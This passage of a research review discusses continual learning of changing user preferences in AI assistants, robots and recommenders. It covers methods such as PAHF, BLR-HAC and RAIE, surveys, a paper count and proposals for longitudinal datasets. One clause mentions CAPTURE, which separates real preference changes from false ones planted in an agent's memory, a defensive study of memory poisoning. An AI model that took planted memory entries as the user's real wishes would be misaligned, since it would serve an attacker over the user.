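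Liang and colleagues prove that without corrections, an agent's expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of requests, even if the person's preferences change only once. The requests look the same before and after the change, so the agent can't detect it. If every correction reveals the right action, each change causes at most one mistake. When a request is ambiguous, the agent can ask k questions that each divide the possibilities evenly into m groups, which reduces the chance of a mistake to at most m⁻ᵏ. If it asked one four-way question about each of 200 ambiguous requests, it would make at most 50 mistakes on average, plus one for each change of preference. The proof assumes that users always answer truthfully and never correct the agent by mistake.

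In four phases, the agent learned each user's preferences, took a test without feedback, learned again after the preferences changed, and took a second test. A household task used 40 simulated users with 30 scenarios per phase, and a shopping task used 20 with 45 scenarios per phase. GPT-4o ran the agent and simulated the users, except that a fixed program judged the purchases. The table gives success rates in the two tests.

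| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household task, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It stopped asking questions because it relied on its old notes. In the shopping task, however, the same agent's success rate rose by 22 points.

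Corrections produced most of the improvement in both tasks. Adding questions raised success by 0.5 to 3.4 points, and the 0.5-point gain, in the household task after the change, is within the margin of error. Questions helped more during learning, when they prevented early mistakes. With GPT-4.1 running the agent, PAHF's household results rose to 82.3% and 78.8%, so part of the remaining error depended on how well the model used its notes.

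The simulated users also made drift easy to recognise. In an example printed in the paper, a user who is given herbal tea says that their preference has changed and they now want coffee. A real person might just say "not that one", which could mean a changed preference, a passing mood or a one-off exception. Liang and colleagues include a prompt that asks a language model whether feedback signals a change or only adds a condition, but they acknowledge that the system doesn't explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback, so the agent can overwrite a correct note if a user misspeaks.

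Their tests also don't include users whose preferences change in only one respect. The household profiles invert the reasoning behind all of a user's preferences, and the shopping profiles reshuffle every feature. One example suggests that a change in one respect is worth testing. Before the change, the agent's summary of its notes lists herbal tea as the user's favourite drink, but iced tea when thirsty. After the correction, it lists only coffee as the favourite. The model may have left out the iced tea exception because it was irrelevant to the request, or it may have deleted it while rewriting the note.

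### Changing a memory or changing weights

A system that stores preferences as written notes can update them after a single sentence from the user. Each user's notes are separate, so editing Ana's can't damage Ben's, and Ana could in principle read and correct hers herself. The system can also archive the old note in case the change was only a passing mood, although PAHF replaces it.

Weights are better suited to evidence that is weak or hard to put into words. From 30 noisy comparisons, a reward model can learn that someone slightly prefers scenic roads, even if they have never said so. It can also represent how strong the preference is and how it trades off against others. A note such as "likes scenic routes" leaves out how many extra minutes the person would accept. But changing the weights usually takes several examples, and if the same weights are used for many people, it can also change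 predictions for everyone else.

Liang and colleagues compared PAHF's notes only with having no memory and with fewer kinds of feedback, so their results don't show that notes are better than other kinds of memory. Their tasks also suit notes, since a short statement can express each preference and the agent picks from four options. Written descriptions of users did poorly in Kirk and colleagues' study, where the chat was open-ended. A sensible system could use notes for what people state and a small set of personal weights for what it infers from their choices.

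### Fast updates for an assistive robot

A robot that helps load a dishwasher can learn from where its owner moves things, but it can't pause for long after every correction. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with BLR-HAC, a method that trains a large network on many simulated users to produce a starting table of scores, one for each combination of object and location. During the task, the robot updates only this table.

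If the robot puts a mug on the top shelf and the owner moves it to the bottom one, the update lowers the mug's score for the top shelf and raises its score for the bottom shelf by the same amount. With 25 objects and 25 locations, an update takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million for updating the large network.

Newman and colleagues gave each simulated user a different random preference after 10 of 20 episodes. Accuracy fell for every method, but BLR-HAC had the smallest drop in all three environments, which had 5, 10 and 25 objects. It then recovered about as well as the large network with 5 and 10 objects, but more slowly with 25. They suggest that the large network made better use of the additional data in the 25-object environment.

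The table itself may be another reason. Correcting the mug changes only the mug's scores, which is ideal when the owner has changed their mind only about mugs. But Newman and colleagues replaced the whole preference, so the robot had to learn the new place for each object separately, which is slow. They didn't test the method with real people, whose changes might be less sweeping.

### Editing preferences in a recommender

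Recommender systems have years of dated records, so researchers can study drift without inventing it. Zeng and colleagues divide viewing or visiting histories into short segments and group similar segments into regions, such as one for horror fans. Each region has its own adapter on top of a frozen recommender. Their method, RAIE, compares each new segment with the existing regions and makes one of three edits:

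- If the segment clearly matches one region, RAIE updates that region's centre and radius.
- If it matches well but a second region is almost as close, RAIE expands the boundary of the best match.
- If it matches no region well, RAIE sets it aside and creates a new region once enough such segments have accumulated.

RAIE then trains each region's adapter on its old and new data. To make a recommendation, it finds the region closest to the user's recent history and uses that adapter. All users share the same regions, so when someone moves from mystery to horror, RAIE can make much of the adjustment by switching to an adapter already trained on other horror fans' data. A short run of comedies could also switch the adapter temporarily without erasing the one for horror.

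Zeng and colleagues used film ratings from MovieLens and business reviews from Yelp. They set up the system on the first half of the time-ordered data, updated it on the next 30%, and tested it on the last 20%. The table shows how often the next film was among the top ten recommendations when the system was built on OpenP5, a recommender based on a language model.

| Method | Earliest period | Latest period |
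|---|---|---|
| No update | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| One adapter for everything | 11.1% | 8.8% |
| One adapter with replay | 26.8% | 8.9% |
| RAIE | 27.7% | 9.4% |

Updating a single adapter more than doubled accuracy on the latest period but halved it on the earliest. Replay restored accuracy on the earliest period, and RAIE did slightly better than replay on both. Across four recommenders and two datasets, RAIE had the highest top-ten accuracy in seven of eight comparisons on the latest period, but in only four of eight on the earliest. So Zeng and colleagues' claim that RAIE consistently performs best is a little too strong.

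These records contain real changes in behaviour, but much of the change may not come from changing preferences. The MovieLens data covers 43,021 users and 4,784 films in the earliest period, and 14,450 users and 9,264 films in the latest. A recommender can fail on the latest period because it was not trained on the new films, even if nobody's taste has changed. To measure changes in preference separately, researchers would need to follow the same users over time as they choose among comparable films.

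Zeng and colleagues also treat accuracy on the earliest period as a measure of knowledge that the system should retain. This makes sense for a viewer who still likes mysteries or may return to them, but if the viewer has lost interest, a high score means that the system still predicts what they used to watch.

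## Why continual preference learning has been studied less

Two surveys from 2026 support the claim that researchers have studied continual preference learning less. In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) review continual learning at three stages of language model training: pre-training on text, fine-tuning on tasks, and alignment with people's preferences and norms. They call alignment "the most under-studied of the three stages" and doubt that this reflects its difficulty or importance. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, calls the interaction between preference learning and continual learning "largely unexplored".

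### A rough count

Chen and Sun's survey covers work from 2020 to early 2026. Its tables of representative papers list 21 on continual pre-training, 18 on continual fine-tuning and six on continual alignment. Going by the survey's descriptions, only three of those six are about learning new preferences in sequence: COPR, CPPO and *LifeAlign* (2025), which adds a memory of earlier preferences. Two of the others are about editing selected parts of a model, and one is about tracing bad behaviour to training data.

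These figures only compare preferences with other things a language model can learn in sequence. The next table roughly compares continual learning of preferences with multi-task and meta-learning of preferences, as of October 2026, for papers that propose or test such methods in chatbots and other language-model agents. It includes *CAPTURE* (2026), which tries to distinguish real changes in a user's preferences from false ones that somebody has planted in an agent's memory.

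| Setting | Papers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task, several people | Park and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Barreto and colleagues; Bose and colleagues; Eldagla and colleagues; Raj; *PAL*; *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*; *Personalized Alignment Revisited*; Kirk and colleagues | 10 |
| Meta-learning, new people | Poddar and colleagues; Kim and Kim; Singh and colleagues; Cai and colleagues | 4 |
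| Continual, one person after another | None | 0 |
| Continual, one objective or dataset after another | Zhang and colleagues (two *COPR* papers); *CPPO*; *LifeAlign*; Bhandari and colleagues | 5 |
| Changes in one person's preferences | Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy; Liang and colleagues; *CAPTURE* | 3 |

This is a convenience sample, so the ratio of 10 to 4 is not a reliable estimate of the proportions in the field. The boundaries are also debatable, since a multi-task method with a frozen basis can add people one at a time. It is striking that the empty row is the one closest to the definition of continual preference learning, though a systematic search might well find papers that belong there. Robotics has come closer, with lifelong IRL in 2018 and FLAIR in 2022.

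Interest in continual preference learning has grown since 2025. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) compares its test of long-term personalisation with nine others, three of which date from 2026 and involve preferences or other facts about a user that change. But research on personalisation as a whole has grown too. Twelve of the 14 multi-task and meta-learning papers in the table date from 2025 or 2026, compared with five of the eight in the last two rows, so the relative gap may not have narrowed.

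Recommender systems are a partial exception. Li and colleagues cite work on drifting tastes in recommender data from as early as 2009. However, Zeng and colleagues write that most work on recommenders built on language models assumes data that hardly change. So drift is an old subject in that field, but the newest systems have some of the same gap. (This rests on two papers' reviews of the literature, not on a count.)

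Existing studies document several obstacles to continual preference learning. We can only infer that any of them explains the shortage of papers, because hard problems can also attract researchers.

### Storing everything and retraining

Developers can often keep all their data and retrain on it, which turns the problem back into multi-task learning. Zeng and colleagues call periodic full retraining common for conventional recommenders, and Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier chatbot project that retrained its models as preferences changed.

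Preference data take up little space, which has plausibly reduced interest in alternatives to storing them. *Drift* (2025), a paper on personalising chatbots, gives the average in the PRISM dataset as 19.5 examples per person. At that rate, a million users would supply 19.5 million comparisons. Storing each one as a list of 4,096 four-byte numbers would take about 320 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

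Authors who object to the cost of retraining are mostly discussing much larger jobs than refitting a small reward model. In their survey, Chen and Sun object to repeating pre-training, and Zhang and colleagues object to repeating RLHF. Zeng and colleagues write that retraining from scratch can make forgetting worse, but this should happen only if the new training set leaves out the old data or contains far more new data than old.

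Retraining is a much weaker answer to drift, because it doesn't tell the company which of Ana's answers are out of date.

### Keeping people's parameters apart

Freezing a shared basis and learning only a few weights per person prevents most of the interference that continual methods are meant to control, so researchers who do this may see no forgetting to study. This explanation is an inference for preference learning, but Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about continual fine-tuning. They find surprisingly few methods that work only by penalising changes to important parameters, and give as one reason that developers now mostly train small adapters, which already provide much of the same protection.

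Their own comparison of seven methods for training one language model on sequences of text tasks supports this. Average forgetting was 40.1 points with plain sequential training of an adapter, 28.4 with elastic weight consolidation, and 9.1 with a separate adapter for each task and a penalty on overlap between adapters.

Storing each customer's weights separately works only while the frozen basis remains adequate. If the company later has to change the basis, earlier customers' stored weights may no longer fit it, as happened to some early tasks in lifelong IRL. Systems with many adapters also have to pick the right one. A login can identify the person, but if that person has several goals, the system still has to work out which one applies.

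### Snapshots of people's preferences

The best-documented obstacle is a shortage of data that follow the same people over time. Li and colleagues point out that real conversations lack a record of when or why a preference changed. Liang and colleagues say that earlier personalisation methods generally rely on static data, and Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy say the same of reward models personalised offline, including meta-learned ones.

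Even datasets that record preferences at a single point in time contain little data from each person. *Drift* compares PRISM with PersonalSum, which has 2.7 examples per person, and PersonalLLM, which has 9,402 per user but uses reward models in place of people. *Drift* used six people for its few-shot tests on PRISM, each with more than 50 labelled pairs.

Researchers therefore invent the changes. *CAPTURE* does this more carefully than most, with 480 synthetic users. Some users replace a preference all at once, some shift gradually over three to five events, and some switch back and forth between two preferences. Others hold two preferences at once, each in a different domain. This covers more hard cases than inverting all of somebody's ratings, but the designers still decide how people change. According to Li and colleagues, none of the nine other benchmarks in their comparison uses human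 data to set up its simulation.

However, the lack of longitudinal data only partly explains why continual preference learning has been studied less, because data collected at one time is enough to study forgetting across people. A researcher could train a model on PRISM's 1,500 participants one at a time, delete each person's training answers afterwards, and test the final model on everyone. Holding out four answers per person would give 6,000 test answers, enough to measure average accuracy with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. I can't see anything in the data that would prevent this experiment.

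### Harder experiments

Continual methods take more work to evaluate. With 20 tasks, testing the model after each stage on every task it has seen so far takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 evaluations, compared with 20 for a multi-task model. Repeating the sequence in 20 random orders, as Mendez and colleagues did, raises the total to 4,200.

Results can depend heavily on the order of tasks. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, plain sequential training scored 34.5 on average with one order and 55.8 with another order of the same tasks. The method with non-overlapping adapters varied by only 1.7 points. The comparison used text tasks rather than preferences, but a result from a single order would be hard to trust for either.

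The burden of extra evaluation may deter researchers, but this is an inference. It might help explain why multi-task preference learning is more popular, but not why preferences are studied less than other subjects within continual learning. Continual fine-tuning has the same burden, yet the survey's tables list three times as many papers on it.

A difficulty specific to preferences could explain why continual preference learning has been studied less. Zhang and colleagues write that when preferences change, the usual RLHF process requires updating three models: the one fine-tuned on example replies, the reward model, and the chatbot trained on the rewards. More than one of these can forget. The reward model might still score replies as Ana would, while the chatbot no longer writes the replies she likes because it has since trained on Ben's prompts. Testing only the chatbot wouldn't reveal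 which model had failed.

The complexity of RLHF is a weaker explanation than it used to be. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model, and PEARL updates a small reward model without changing the chatbot. If complexity had been the main barrier, we might expect more papers on continual preference learning by now.

### Memories in place of training

Kirk and colleagues write that deployed assistants typically personalise their replies by adding information about the user to the prompt. A developer who expects this to work has little reason to study forgetting in a model's weights, though this too is an inference. Recent results suggest that the method works less well than such a developer would expect.

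Li and colleagues generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally, a life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences. For instance, someone who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and wants direct answers. The model must then pick which of five replies suits the user best. When the preference has changed, one of the replies fits the old preference.

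The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time, and all 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. But the average difference was only 2.7 percentage points, so most of the difficulty had little to do with change. Accuracy was low on unchanged preferences too, partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

In a smaller test of 200 questions, Li and colleagues isolated the problem better by giving two newer models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. When the models first wrote notes on the same conversations and then answered from the notes, they scored only 21.5% and 42.0%.

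People can usually make the inference. Given the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators chose the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 items, although their task was easier. So memories and prompts don't yet remove the need for other methods. But the experiment didn't test continual weight training, which might miss the same hints.

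### The case for continual methods

Continual methods save the most compute when the language model itself has to learn the preferences, because retraining it takes a lot of compute. They could also reduce the need to store people's answers. Chen and colleagues note that replay raises unresolved privacy concerns when it keeps raw samples, and that the original data sometimes become unavailable. Some methods train on synthetic examples instead of stored data.

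The need to delete user data doesn't clearly favor continual learning. If Ana asks the company to remove her data, retraining without her answers also removes their influence on the shared weights. A continual learner that deleted her answers long ago has no simple way to undo their effect on those weights. If the model also has separate weights for each person, Ana's are the easiest to remove.

In a deployment study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found that participants often revised their ratings of a model's replies after acting on them, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance. This is good evidence that a single rating can be misleading, but it doesn't necessarily show that people's preferences drifted. Someone who lowers a rating after discovering that the advice was wrong may value accuracy as much as before.

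*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a system fitted to their preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. This also complicates the case for continual learning, because if an assistant keeps sending Ana down the motorway until she comes to like it, a continual learner would record the change as a success.

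### Data for a fair test

A good dataset would follow several hundred people for a year or more and ask them to compare replies every few weeks. Some comparisons should be repeated exactly, so that a changed answer can't be due to different options, and others should be new, so that a model can't succeed by memorising. Participants should also record relevant events. Some should use an assistant that never adapts, which would help show how much adaptation itself changes people.

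Researchers also need to ask some of the study's questions twice in one session, to measure how often answers differ by chance. Someone who chooses the coast road 88% of the time will give two different answers to the same question 21% of the time, even if their preference hasn't changed. If 27% of answers differ between one month and the next, only the extra six percentage points suggest drift.

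Li and colleagues have released the closest thing to this. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, each time rating 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, risk and work style. Participants also described new experiences they had planned. For each one, they listed six preferences it might affect and rated them before the event and two weeks after. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That figure includes any changes that would have happened without the event. Participants rated preferences about their lives, not AI replies, so the data can't be used directly to train a reward model for a chatbot.

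*CAPTURE* includes a study of 40 people's preferences among AI replies over four to six sessions, but it lasted only two to three weeks. In PRISM and its follow-up, 530 people judged replies in 2023 and again in 2025. A researcher could fit each person's weights to the first round and test them on the second. Lower accuracy wouldn't prove that preferences had drifted, because the chatbots and replies were also different. With only two rounds, the researcher also couldn't tell when a change happened.

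Those participants' written preferences suggest that drift may be slow, which could have kept interest in studying it low. The share using chatbots daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3% between the rounds. Yet when Kirk and colleagues let people edit their 2023 statements of how AI should behave, fewer than half did, and the edits were mostly small. The only kind of preference that became significantly more common was for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.
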